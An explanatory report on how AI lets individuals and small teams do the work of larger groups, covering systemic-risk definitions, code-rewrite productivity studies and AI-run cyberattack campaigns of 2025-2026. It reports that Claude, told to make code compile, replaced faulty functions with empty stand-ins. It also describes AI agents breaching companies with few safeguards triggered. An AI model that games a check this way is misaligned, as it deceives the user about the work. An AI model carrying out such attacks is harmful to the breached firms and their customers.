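# How AI amplifies the reach of a few actors, and the systemic risk that results

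## What does it mean for AI to amplify a few actors, and what is systemic risk?

Artificial intelligence (AI) amplifies an actor when it lets one person or a small team do what used to take a larger organisation. A programmer who directs several AI systems can produce software that once took a department to write, and a fraudster can use AI to converse with hundreds of victims at the same time. An actor's reach is how much they can change in the world with the people, money and tools available to them. Reach describes only capacity, so a vaccine researcher and a poisoner may have similar reach despite opposite intentions.

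Earlier technologies, such as explosives and computer networks, also extended the reach of small groups. Advanced AI is different because it can substitute for skilled labour in many fields, and small groups have usually lacked skilled labour. Most of the added reach is welcome, and it endangers a whole society or economy only under particular conditions. Economists have studied these conditions for decades under the name of systemic risk, which is the risk that a whole system breaks down rather than just some of its parts.

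### Small groups and controllers

"A few actors" can mean two different sets of people. One set is small groups, meaning individuals or teams outside the leading developers who use AI that anyone can buy or download. For example, two people might rent an AI agent and have it search thousands of company networks for security holes. An AI agent is a system that uses software tools to pursue a task over many steps with little human input. Some small groups prefer an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, because its maker cannot watch how they use it or take it back.

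Controllers of frontier AI are the company leaders and officials who decide how to build and use the most capable AI systems at a given time. For example, a chief executive could keep a newly trained model off the market and set thousands of copies of it to work on the company's own projects. Outsiders might never learn what the model can do. The law may still apply, however, as Andrš (2026) warned companies in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, because European rules may cover models they never release.

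When small groups gain from AI, more people can do a given thing, though each remains weak compared with a government or a large firm. When controllers gain from the same technology, their number hardly changes, but the most that a single actor can do increases. Small groups depend on terms set by a controller when they rent their AI, but not when they run open-weight models.

### An old worry

Fear of what people could do with new knowledge is older than AI. In "Can We Survive Technology?" (1955), the mathematician John von Neumann, who had helped to design the atomic bomb, wrote mainly about nuclear weapons and deliberate changes to the climate, but he meant the argument to apply to technology in general. He wrote that useful and harmful techniques lie so close together that nobody can "separate the lions from the lambs", and that because the effects now covered the entire earth, people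 could no longer absorb them by spreading out over more territory. He offered no cure beyond patience and a long run of small, correct decisions. Only governments could have produced the dangers he had in mind, however, and he said little about how small a group could cause effects on that scale.

Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, argued in a 2000 magazine essay, "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", that individuals and small groups would be able to misuse genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics because these would require mostly knowledge. Nuclear weapons, by contrast, had required rare materials and large installations. Three years later, in *Our Final Century*, the astronomer Martin Rees wrote that present civilisation had no better than even odds of lasting until 2100, citing laboratory mistakes as well as malice among the reasons.

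The physicist Michael Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, quotes von Neumann and pictures the worry as two curves that rise together as understanding grows, one for the good that an ordinary person or small group can do and one for the damage. The damage curve is still low today. When Anders Behring Breivik killed 77 people in Norway, the country grieved and changed its policing, but humanity as a whole was never in danger. The Aum Shinrikyo cult in Japan, however, sought weapons to kill nearly everyone, and Nielsen thinks a similar cult would find the task far easier now. How high the damage curve can go depends on whether scientists ever discover cheap and simple "recipes for ruin", which is disputed.

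Artificial superintelligence would make the curves steeper. Nielsen defines it as a system that learns to do nearly all intellectual work far better than people. Critics answer that science is limited by more than intelligence, because researchers must also observe many facts, some of which take a long time to observe. Nielsen partly agrees, and expects such systems to remove many of today's bottlenecks but run into new ones. Nielsen does not offer a full argument for this judgement.

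Nielsen extends the older writers' arguments by arguing that an AI system can be dangerous even when it is obedient. In his view, how much power a system gives its user or itself matters more than whether it goes rogue and acts against its makers' wishes, though much discussion of AI danger is about rogue systems. A perfectly obedient system could do enormous harm in the service of a ruler such as Vladimir Putin or a small group such as Aum Shinrikyo. Making AI do as its operator wishes would therefore not solve the problem of amplification. It might even make the problem worse, because a reliable tool extends its owner's reach further than an unreliable one.

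The equivalence has limits. A human operator has accomplices who may talk, a bank account that police can freeze and, usually, a fear of prison. Methods that stop people may therefore do nothing against a rogue system, and vice versa. Nielsen makes the related point that devices that enhance human intelligence might help people resist a rogue AI but also give malicious people new means of attack.

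### Systemic risk in finance

An actor with greater reach could start more harm. Whether that harm spreads beyond its first victims depends on the system where it occurs, and research on banking is the natural place to begin studying this.

*What Is Systemic Risk* (Kaufman and Scott, 2003) gives the most widely used definition of systemic risk, "the risk or probability of breakdowns in an entire system". The failure of a single part is not enough. The visible sign of systemic risk is that most or all of the parts move together, as when banks fail in clusters. Kaufman and Scott found that writers used the term in three ways.

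- A *big shock* hits most of the economy at nearly the same time. This usage leaves open how the damage travels from one institution to another.
- In a *chain reaction*, Bank A fails to repay Bank B, the loss exceeds B's own capital, and B then fails to repay Bank C. Only A need suffer the original blow. A governor of the Bank of England compared such banks to roped mountaineers, who can pull one another off a rock face.
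- A *common shock* requires no debts between the banks. After one failure, creditors look for other banks with similar investments and withdraw their money before anybody knows which of them are sound.

Kaufman and Scott doubted that the chain reaction happens often, and one of their cases shows that a very large failure need not be systemic. Continental Illinois was the seventh-largest bank in the United States when it failed in 1984, and nearly 2,300 other banks had deposits with it or had lent to it. The public deposit insurer protected all its creditors, so none of those banks lost anything. Congressional staff calculated what would have happened without that protection. If creditors had lost sixty cents of every dollar, more than ten times the actual loss, 27 banks would have become insolvent. At ten cents, none would have. These figures do not prove that chains are rare, because they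 cover only direct losses, not panic, and Kaufman and Scott were writing five years before the crisis of 2008. But they do show that size and even a great number of connections are not enough to make a failure systemic. The other banks had kept their exposures small relative to their capital, so that capital could absorb losses and stop them from spreading further.

*What is systemic risk anyway* (2009), a blog post from the Atlanta Fed, one of the US central bank's regional banks, called the definition imprecise. It noted that another definition, which relied on words such as "confidence" and "uncertainty", would cover an earthquake, a jump in the oil price or a coup.

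*Systemic Risk*, by the legal scholar Steven Schwarcz (2008), defines the term more narrowly. An economic shock sets off a chain of failures or significant losses among financial institutions or markets, and capital becomes more expensive or harder to obtain as a result. The effect on capital matters most because it reaches everyone outside the chain who needs to borrow. Schwarcz also separates systemic risk from *systematic* risk, the ordinary market swings that hurt almost all investors and that nobody can avoid by spreading investments, and warns against calling any big financial failure "systemic" after the event. The hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management came close to default in 1998 with such large commitments to other institutions that the US Federal Reserve arranged a settlement of its debts. Schwarcz mentions a later hedge fund failure, Amaranth, which posed little systemic risk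 because its losses fell in a fairly small and isolated market.

European law also defines systemic risk in finance. The regulation that set up the European Systemic Risk Board, the EU body that monitors the stability of the financial system, refers to a disruption of that system that could have "serious negative consequences for the internal market and the real economy". Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, point out that this definition requires both danger to the system itself and severe harm to those who depend on it. Unlike Schwarcz's definition, it does not specify how the first leads to the second. All three definitions presuppose an identifiable system with members and a function, so an account of AI and systemic risk has to name one too, such as the payment network or a country's hospitals.

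### The definition in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, gives the term another meaning. Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues (2024), in *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, reproduce its Article 3(65). A systemic risk there is one "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models, meaning models that can serve many different tasks. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. And it must be able to spread at scale "across the value chain", from the model to the products that other firms build on it. (Reach in this article means how widely a model circulates, and has nothing to do with the capacity of an actor.)

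High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. To make this definition workable, legislators set a threshold. The European Commission's *Article 51* presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic, such as one multiplication). A chip that performs 10^15 of these a second would need about 317 years to reach the threshold, while ten thousand such chips running nonstop would need under twelve days. The Commission may also designate a model that has an equivalent impact, regardless of how much computation its training took. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers of designated models, including open-source ones, must notify the Commission and take steps to keep the models safe and secure.

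According to the European Commission, the threshold was meant to capture the most advanced models, which at the time came from a handful of companies. In April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models would soon pass it and that the Commission had not committed to updating it, though experts and governments had asked for an update. The European Union's amending law of July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), left the definition and the threshold unchanged, so both were in place when the rules on AI models became enforceable on 2 August 2026 (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026).

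Hacker and colleagues have a deeper objection than the out-of-date number, which is easy to replace. They object that the Act ties systemic risk to the capabilities of single models, whereas decades of research in finance concern the interactions between parts. They argue that such a threshold may miss a modest system deep inside critical infrastructure and catch a huge model that hardly anyone uses. Under the reading of "specific" that they think prevails, a danger counts only if it is markedly greater in the most advanced models than in lesser ones, so a danger that is severe in all of them is excluded. A model can also lose its systemic status because stronger ones appear, even if its risks and users haven't changed.

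Some of this criticism is a little hard on the legislators. Recital 110, in the Act's explanatory preamble, mentions the effects of interaction between systems and a possible chain reaction affecting an entire city or field of activity. Regulators also need a test that companies can apply before putting a model on the market, when nobody can yet measure these interactions. Hacker and colleagues accept that such thresholds may be sensible policy but object to building them into the meaning of systemic risk, and they seem right about this.

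The Act's definition is closer to the idea of reach, because a test of capability is a rough guide to what somebody could do with a model. The code of practice that accompanies the Act supports this reading. It specifies four systemic risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over the AI itself. For all but the last, the usual fear is what a user might accomplish, with little attention to how fragile the surrounding system is. Uuk and colleagues adopt the Act's definition, which they openly say departs from the one in finance, and apply it so broadly that "systemic" means little more than "large". From 86 academic works they drew up 13 categories of systemic risk, which range from financial instability to large-scale harm to animals.

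### When a large harm is not a systemic one

Hacker and colleagues propose four criteria in place of the Act's test, which they derive from definitions in finance, nuclear safety and the study of complex systems:

1. the scale and scope of the expected damage;
2. collective harm, beyond the sum of what individuals suffer;
3. the possibility that the harm is irreversible;
4. complexity, such as close interconnection, which lets a failure cascade in ways that are hard to predict or contain.

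Suppose that a small group uses an AI agent to steal half a billion dollars from a large bank. If the bank's capital covers the loss, customers keep their deposits, other banks receive what they are owed, and only the shareholders lose money. Now suppose that the same group, with the same tools and the same reach, instead disables the firm that processes most of a country's card payments for a week. The direct damage might cost less to repair, but shops cannot sell, suppliers go unpaid, and people lose a working means of payment that they all shared.

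The severity of a harm, like its size, is a poor guide to whether it is systemic. Breivik's killings were irreversible and shook Norway, but they did not set off further failures in the services Norwegians relied on. Hacker and colleagues give a milder example involving AI, in which ChatGPT falsely linked a Norwegian man to the murder of children. This was a serious wrong to him, but it is not systemic as long as such errors remain exceptional. Conversely, if hundreds of applications for hiring, lending and content moderation rely on one biased model, its errors can distort whole institutions even if no single decision does serious harm.

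The criteria for systemic risk are less strict than they appear. Hacker and colleagues do not settle how many criteria a harm must meet, and they found that discrimination, false AI output and environmental damage all qualified. Kaufman and Scott would probably have excluded at least some environmental damage, because a data centre can raise everyone's electricity bill without breaking the power grid. Irreversibility cannot be essential, since banking systems do recover from crises. Collective harm and the capacity to cascade are the most useful criteria for distinguishing systemic risks from other harms.

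They also apply differently to the two kinds of actor. A small group has to find a point from which damage will spread, or act at the same time as many others. An actor that controls frontier AI may already be at such a point. If hundreds of services run on a model that one company can change overnight, one faulty update could disable them all, even if none of the services depends on another.

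## How does AI let a few people do what used to need many?

A large project needs labour, expertise, coordination, money and often materials, and few individuals have ever had enough of all five. AI affects the supply of some of these far more than others. The clearest evidence comes from software, because programmers adopted AI early and their tools record nearly everything they do.

### What an undertaking needs

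Bun is a program that runs software written in the programming language JavaScript. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote the first version alone in a year, before AI could help, in another language called Zig. By 2026 Bun had grown to 535,496 lines of Zig and suffered from crashes and memory leaks of a kind that a third language, Rust, mostly prevents. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) guesses that three engineers who knew the program well would have needed about a year to translate it by hand. They could not have fixed or improved anything else in that time, so the team would never have attempted it. In May 2026 he supervised many copies of Claude, an AI model, as they translated the whole program in eleven days. Claude's maker, Anthropic, had bought Bun five months earlier.

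AI supplies labour more freely than anything else. About 64 copies of Claude worked on Bun simultaneously, day and night, writing up to 1,300 lines a minute. One engineer working for eleven days, instead of three for a year, used roughly a hundredth of the human time, not counting the repairs that followed. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, reports an estimate that nearly two billion AI agents could soon exist, though this is an upper bound and assumes that they run on cheap models.

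AI also supplies expertise, but the user has to notice its gaps. Claude was proficient enough in both languages to translate 1,448 files. But when Sumner asked for code that would compile (convert into a program that can run), Claude began replacing faulty functions with empty stand-ins, which removed the errors along with the functions' intended behavior. Sumner caught this and changed the instructions. Even the newest models have such gaps. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a test from November 2026 in which six models, including the top two in its capability ranking, attempted real tasks from Epoch AI's office. None met its standard for an employee.

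AI makes coordination much easier. A team of ten people contains 45 pairs who may need to keep each other informed, and a team of 64 contains 2,016. Sumner replaced most of that communication with a fixed routine, in which one copy of Claude translated a file, two others saw only the result and looked for faults, and a fourth applied the corrections. This failed at first because copies that shared a folder began undoing one another's work within about two minutes. Sumner had the commands that caused this banned, and a single change to the instructions applied to every copy. A human manager would have had to persuade dozens of people, any of whom might have objected.

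The work still takes money, but less than it used to. The translation would have cost about $165,000 at the prices Anthropic charges its customers, which is probably much less than three experienced engineers cost for a year. Most individuals could not spend that much on a project that might fail, and Sumner did not expect this one to work when he started.

AI helps least with the physical side of a project. It can help design a part or find a supplier, but someone still has to buy the steel, book the laboratory and wait for the experiment to finish. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* forecasts that by 2030 the physical side of scientific research will probably have advanced proportionally less than the digital side. AI therefore extends a small group's reach most in projects that consist almost entirely of text and code.

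### Multiplier or substitute

In military usage, a force multiplier is anything that lets a force achieve what would otherwise need a larger one. AI is a multiplier in a stricter sense when it scales skill the user already has, and a substitute when it supplies skill the user lacks.

Suppose a novice finishes two tasks a week and an expert finishes eight. If AI only multiplies skill, tripling everyone's output, the novice finishes six and the expert 24, and the gap between them grows from six tasks to 18. If AI only substitutes for skill, so that anyone can finish seven, the novice rises to seven and the expert stays at eight. The first effect raises the most that one capable person can do, which makes a few skilled offenders more dangerous. The second increases the number of capable people, which creates new offenders. Anyone worried about misuse therefore has to know which effect is at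 work.

The early evidence from programming favoured substitution. Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) combined three randomised trials with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company. Randomly chosen developers received a tool that suggests the next piece of code as they type. They completed about 26% more tasks, though the estimate has a wide margin of error. Less experienced developers used the tool more and gained more from it.

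The evidence on newer tools is less clear. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026 and compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI. Output was measured in pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that colleagues review before accepting. It rose by 27% for ordinary engineers, 42% for senior engineers and 39% for the grade above them, but the differences between these three groups are small enough to be due to chance. Managers gained the most, at 86%. They had written little code before, probably more for lack of time than lack of skill, so AI may have made up for a shortage of time rather than knowledge.

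Output gains depended more on how much people used AI tools than on their rank. The heaviest quarter of users roughly tripled their output, average users gained between 5% and 26%, and light users gained nothing. It is uncertain whether heavy use caused the gains, because productive people may find more uses for AI.

Other studies differ on whether AI helps less experienced or more experienced workers most. He et al. cite research in which less experienced workers gained most in writing and customer support, and other research in which AI widened the gap between programmers because experienced ones were better at checking and debugging its output. In a randomised trial by Becker et al. (2025), however, experienced open-source developers worked 19% slower with AI than without it.

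These findings may differ because some results are harder to judge than others. A customer notices quickly whether a reply solves the problem, so a novice can rely on AI without understanding why the reply is good. In a long project, an error may stay hidden for weeks, and the user must know enough to look for it. Bun was such a project. Before translation began, Sumner spent about three hours working out with Claude how each Zig pattern should look in Rust, and he later read much of the new code alongside the old. The programmer Willison (2026) called the result an "extremely sophisticated piece of agentic engineering". Sumner could also build a program of this kind alone without AI, so his reach was already unusual.

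All of these programming studies compare professionals with other professionals, so they provide little evidence about what a complete beginner can now do. As the models improve, they also start to replace expertise that they previously only amplified. Sumner had other copies of Claude do most of the checking for errors, and they caught mistakes in code that looked plausible and compiled. Each step handed to AI in this way lets a less skilled person take on work that used to require an expert's judgment, although someone must still know that the step is needed.

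### What small teams have built

GitHub, Microsoft's code-hosting company, rewrote the system that runs its AI coding agent in Rust. The new version has more than 800,000 lines of code. According to *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026), a single engineer, Stephen Toub, drove most of the work over about three and a half months, with a team supporting him. He estimated that the AI cost about $120,000, that the project took roughly three weeks of his own time, and that a whole team would once have needed a year or two. In *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, Toub (2026) says a rewrite of this size was not affordable before AI agents.

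GitHub moved the Copilot runtime to Rust one component at a time and kept releasing new versions throughout. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports 128 pull requests, averaging more than 6,000 lines each, and mentions automated tests and human review. Few people can study 6,000 lines closely, so GitHub must have relied heavily on the tests.

Rewrites suit AI unusually well, as Engineer's Codex points out, because the old program describes in detail what the new one should do. A new product has no such description, and its makers discover what they want partly by trying things. Even in a rewrite, agents are likely to miss behaviour of the old program that nobody wrote down. Sumner found 19 bugs that the translation of Bun had introduced, most of them from code that looked the same in both languages but worked differently. He has fixed them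 all, and the new version also fixes 128 older bugs.

AI can also help a small team build software from scratch. At OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, three engineers started with an empty folder and directed the company's coding agent, Codex. After five months, they had a product with around a million lines of code and had merged roughly 1,500 pull requests. Codex even wrote the first version of the file that tells agents how to work on the project. At the e-commerce company Shopify, a core team of six engineers rebuilt the Shop app in twelve weeks, according to Engineer's Codex.

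Each of these small teams had a large company funding it, and most had existing users and years of earlier work to draw on. Their results are good evidence that AI raises output per engineer, but much weaker evidence that three people without such backing could run a business that used to employ fifty. Showing that would require revenue and headcount figures from independent firms. A business has to find customers as well as write code, and app store data suggest that finding customers has not become easier.

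Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) examined four large app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's, in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*. The number of new apps has risen since mid-2025, sharply in two of the four. But total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four, and a growing share of them failed to reach even a modest audience. Either many of the extra apps are poor or users need longer to discover them, and the data cannot settle which. The study leaves out software that companies make for their own use or sell to other companies, where a small team may do better.

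### Why the whole speeds up less than its parts

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that the part of a job that nobody speeds up limits the gain from speeding up the rest. Suppose a project takes 100 hours, 80 for writing code and 20 for deciding what to build and checking the result. If AI makes the writing ten times faster, the writing takes eight hours and the project takes 28, so the project goes about 3.6 times faster. If AI makes the writing a hundred times faster, the project takes 20.8 hours and goes 4.8 times faster. Even if the writing took no time, the other 20 hours would remain, so the project could never go more than five times faster.

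In general, if a share *p* of the work goes *s* times faster, the whole goes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

As *s* grows, the second term shrinks towards zero and the factor approaches 1 / (1 − *p*), which is five when *p* is 80%.

Demirer and colleagues found a similar pattern among more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They matched each developer who adopted AI with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools. They measured output at successive stages, from lines of code to finished versions that users can install. The table shows the factor by which output grew once developers had adopted all three generations of tools, from automatic suggestions to agents that work unattended.

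| Stage of the work | Output after adopting AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved bundles of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. If Amdahl's formula applied exactly, coding would have made up only about 36% of the work behind a release, and even instant coding would produce only about 1.6 times as many releases as before.

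The real relationship is a little looser, because people can sometimes trade one kind of work for another. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is zero when extra code cannot replace any human effort at the next stage and rises as replacement gets easier. Demirer and colleagues estimate it at 0.25, which is low enough that unlimited code would still yield a limited number of releases as long as people have to do the later stages.

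In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a company studied by He and colleagues told engineers to double the pull requests they completed within a year. The company paid for AI tools without capping their use, so its results are closer to a best case than to an average. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, and the company first came close to its target in the tenth month. Output was also rising for other reasons, and the cautious estimate is that AI itself multiplied output by about 1.46.

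The company's total volume of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as much to read. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. AI reviewers filled much of the gap, covering about 84% of pull requests by the end. It is reassuring that developers did not reverse or repair changes any more often than before, but a security hole can remain in a program for years without anyone reversing the change that introduced it.

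A group can therefore raise Amdahl's limit by shrinking the slow part of the work, either by giving it to AI, as this company did with review, or by having done it in advance. People had already spent years putting their judgement into Bun's automated tests, which made more than a million separate checks. Because the tests were not written in Zig, they worked unchanged on the Rust version. Older code often lacks such advantages, which may help explain why AI raised output at the company by 44% in projects begun since 2022 but by only about 12% in older ones, an increase that could be due to chance.

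Some groups can also skip checking the AI's output. A hospital must check the software that doses its patients, but a fraudster loses little if half of his messages are clumsy. Measurements from careful commercial work may therefore underestimate how much AI helps people who can tolerate frequent failures.

Even for Bun, writing the code was only part of the work. Sumner merged the translation on 14 May after it passed every test, but the team then put it through eleven rounds of security review. On 8 July the new version was still available only as a preview, although Anthropic had been using it in its own coding tool since June.

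### How fast reach spreads

In 2026 a project like Sumner's needed a large budget and a model the public could not yet use. How long these remain obstacles depends on how fast prices fall and how soon open-weight models catch up.

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games. The cost of a given score fell by about 47% a quarter, or about thirteenfold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model could answer 75% of the questions on a PhD-level science exam for about 30 cents each. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model did equally well for 0.04 cents per question.

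The cost of an AI capability falls fastest when the capability is new. It drops about 75-fold a year at first and only 4.7-fold a year two years later, so a new capability is expensive for only a short time. One possible reason for the steep early drop is that companies can charge a premium until competitors catch up. The exact rate is uncertain and depends heavily on the test. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates that range from about threefold to a thousandfold a year.

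If costs fell thirteenfold a year, the $165,000 for Bun would become about $13,000 after one year and under $1,000 after two. A gifted student could then attempt what a well-funded company did in 2026. The cost of real projects will probably fall more slowly, because they need repeated attempts and somebody to check them, whereas an exam comes with an answer key.

Reach remains unequal as AI gets cheaper, because those with money buy more of it. He et al. studied a company whose spending on its main AI coding tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026. Each developer's output rose only about 1.7-fold over the same period, so the AI cost per pull request rose more than tenfold. A small group on a fixed budget can therefore buy last year's capability for very little and still fall behind a rich group that uses far more of this year's.

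Open-weight models also help people who can afford a closed model but have been banned by its seller. Epoch AI found that from January to May 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on its combined capability index. The gap was about the same as that between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

Open-weight models lag further than average in some fields. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag at six to seven months for cyber skills and about seven for visual and spatial reasoning, measured with photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. There is no clear sign that the gap is closing, since the average lag was already only about three months in October 2025. The largest open-weight models also need more computing power than most people own. But in August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card were a year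 or less behind the best models.

A company that refuses to let its newest model do something dangerous can expect several months, perhaps a year, before someone can do the same thing with a model that nobody can supervise. Defenders can use this time to prepare, but only if they know which dangerous capability to expect.

The lag also understates how far ahead the controllers of frontier AI are. Epoch AI measures it from a model's public release, but people inside the leading companies can use the model before then, for as long as the company chooses to hold it back. Sumner, for example, translated Bun with a version of Claude Fable 5 that Anthropic had not yet released.

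## How much more can small groups of attackers do, and do defenders keep up?

Breaking into computers is almost entirely work with text and code, so AI should extend a small group's reach more in this field than in most others. Attackers can also fail often without losing much. In September 2025, a campaign that AI largely carried out had about thirty targets. A year later, one person's AI agents were attacking more than 1,200 websites. It is far less certain how much the harm has grown and whether defenders are keeping up. Whether they keep up depends on the offence–defence balance, meaning the resources needed to do harm compared with those needed to prevent it.

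### The campaigns of 2025 and 2026

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed that spies were using its coding agent, Claude Code. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a group that the company confidently links to the Chinese state tried to break into about thirty organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and succeeded in a few cases. AI did 80–90% of the work, and people made perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign. A summary of the case by the law firm Paul, Weiss, *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack*, puts the human work in key phases at 20 minutes at most, compared with several hours for Claude.

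A state backed this group, so its campaign is weak evidence of what two amateurs could do. Anthropic later observed that the group had used about as many techniques as a medium-risk attacker, but stood out because it had an AI agent coordinate them. Claude made mistakes, such as inventing passwords and presenting public information as secret. About a month after the disclosure, Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* still described fully autonomous attacks as out of reach.

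In June 2026 researchers at OALABS described a much less capable attacker. He had copied AI agents onto someone else's server, and the server's owner noticed and gave the researchers all of the attacker's files. According to Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies*, the files contained more than 1,000 sessions and documented breaches of at least 14 companies. His requests were vague, and Claude supplied most of the technical knowledge. Across those sessions Claude flagged only nine policy violations, and OpenAI's Codex flagged one. He also asked Claude to edit his CV, which included his full name. The researchers found no sign that he had made any money.

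On 30 July the security company Palo Alto Networks published its analysis of a cyberattack campaign that a Chinese-speaking hacker started with a single instruction to an AI. The hacker then left the AI alone and it chose its own targets, according to UT Austin RSOC's *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own*.

*How one hacker used AI agents and a few thousand dollars* (Satter, 2026), a Reuters investigation, covers the best-documented case. On 25 September a Chinese-speaking hacker directed AI agents to attack online shops in the United States, Canada, Australia and Japan, using instructions of fewer than 100 Chinese characters. By mid-October the agents had tried more than 1,200 sites and broken into sites belonging to more than 100 companies, including the farm-equipment maker Deere and the engine manufacturer Cummins. A successful break-in typically took about 23 hours. Snorre Fagerland,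 a researcher at the security company NorForge, could watch the attacks because the hacker had left the control system exposed on the internet. Fagerland estimated that the AI had cost about $5,000.

The hacker was using Cairn, a free program that lets several AI agents work on a problem together. Another free program, Artex, was also spreading quickly. On 13 November, the FBI (2026) warned that Artex lets people with minimal technical skill attack many organisations at once, and that some intruders had gained high-level access in under three hours. Attackers using it took personal data on about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. Its developer, who said he had meant it for authorised security tests, withdrew it on 8 October, but copies kept circulating. By early November, researchers could see more than 1,600 installations on the open internet. Both criminals and governments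 were using it, according to Greig (2026), in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at 'machine speed'*.

*The terrifying rise of AI hacking tools* (Sabin, 2026) reports more counts from security companies. CrowdStrike saw one group use Artex against more than 200 organisations in 11 days in October. Palo Alto Networks attributed 25 operations against at least 19 organisations to Chinese-speaking hackers who used Cairn in August and September. Sabin doesn't say how many attacks succeeded in either case.

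On 16 November Google announced what its analysts believe is the first attack that AI ran from beginning to end. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) reports that the victims' data pointed to French websites in media, entertainment and education. The full title of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) includes the phrase "significant threshold". Whether this attack was the first depends on the definition of a fully automated attack, because the hackers in July and September had also left their agents to work alone. Google's claim is broader, since its analysts say that AI both found and exploited the software flaws.

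### What a breach costs

The table sets out what investigators have published about five of these campaigns.

| Attacker | Targets | Breaches | Cost of AI | Human effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-linked group, September 2025 | about 30 | a small number | unpublished | 4–6 decisions per campaign |
| Low-skilled individual, described June 2026 | unknown | at least 14 | unknown | vague requests over 1,000+ sessions |
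| Individual using Cairn, from 25 September 2026 | more than 1,200 | more than 100 | about $5,000 | under 100 characters of instructions |
| Group using Artex, October 2026 | more than 200 | unpublished | unpublished | unpublished |
| Russian-speaking hackers, described November 2026 | unpublished | unpublished | unpublished | none during the attack |

Only the Cairn case comes with enough figures to calculate a price. About 100 successes in 1,200 attempts is a success rate of roughly 8%. Dividing $5,000 by 1,200 gives about $4 per attempt, and dividing it by 100 gives $50 per breach. In general,

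cost per breach = cost per attempt / success rate.

Better defences therefore raise the attacker's costs even when they are far from perfect. If the targets had been secure enough to cut the success rate from 8% to 1%, each breach would have cost about $417. That is still little for a criminal who hopes to steal thousands of dollars. If AI prices fell thirteenfold in a year, the rate Roodman and Bye measured on tests, the cost would drop to about $32.

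The saving in labour is even more striking. A hundred break-ins at 23 hours each come to 2,300 hours, not counting the time spent on some 1,100 failed attempts. One person working full-time at the same pace would need more than a year to do this. The hacker's agents took about three weeks because many worked at once.

The $50 covers only gaining access, not the hacker's time, any earlier failed campaigns or whatever it takes to turn that access into money. It is also one researcher's estimate for the most prolific of the hackers he was watching, so a typical attacker probably pays more.

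The number of breaches also doesn't measure harm. Satter could not establish how much data the hacker had taken. Deere said it had no indication that anyone had accessed sensitive information. The appliance company SharkNinja said the hacker had reached a separate site that held only product support information. Cummins was investigating a site that an outside supplier ran for it. Companies have reasons to play down a breach, but these replies suggest that many of the hundred break-ins did limited damage.

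Other campaigns clearly did hurt people. In September the Israeli firm Gambit Security documented one in which hackers with AI agents breached 25 companies and stole at least 600,000 credit card records. In October an attacker got into the accounts of 1.4% of users of OpenCode, an AI coding platform, and spent their money. Some of them lost as much as $1,700, according to *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* (Forlini, 2026). The published reports on all these campaigns mention stolen data and money, but none mentions the shutdown of a service that a whole society relies on.

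Harm has probably grown more slowly than the number of breaches, because AI speeds up the break-in but a thief must still find something worth stealing, sell it or extort the owner, and hide the proceeds. Amdahl made the same point about computers, where speeding up one part of a task still leaves the time taken by the other parts. The low-skilled attacker of June 2026, for example, had data from at least 14 companies and a list of AI-written suggestions for making money from it, but apparently never earned anything.

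This protects victims less than it seems to, because the attacker's costs are so low. The hacker with the $5,000 AI bill could cover it with $5,000 from just one of his hundred victims. Small firms that were once too poor to justify a week of a skilled criminal's time may now be worth attacking at $50 each. Varun Chandrasekaran, a computer engineer at the University of Illinois, told Forlini that such prices change the economics of breaking into systems.

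### How far to trust these reports

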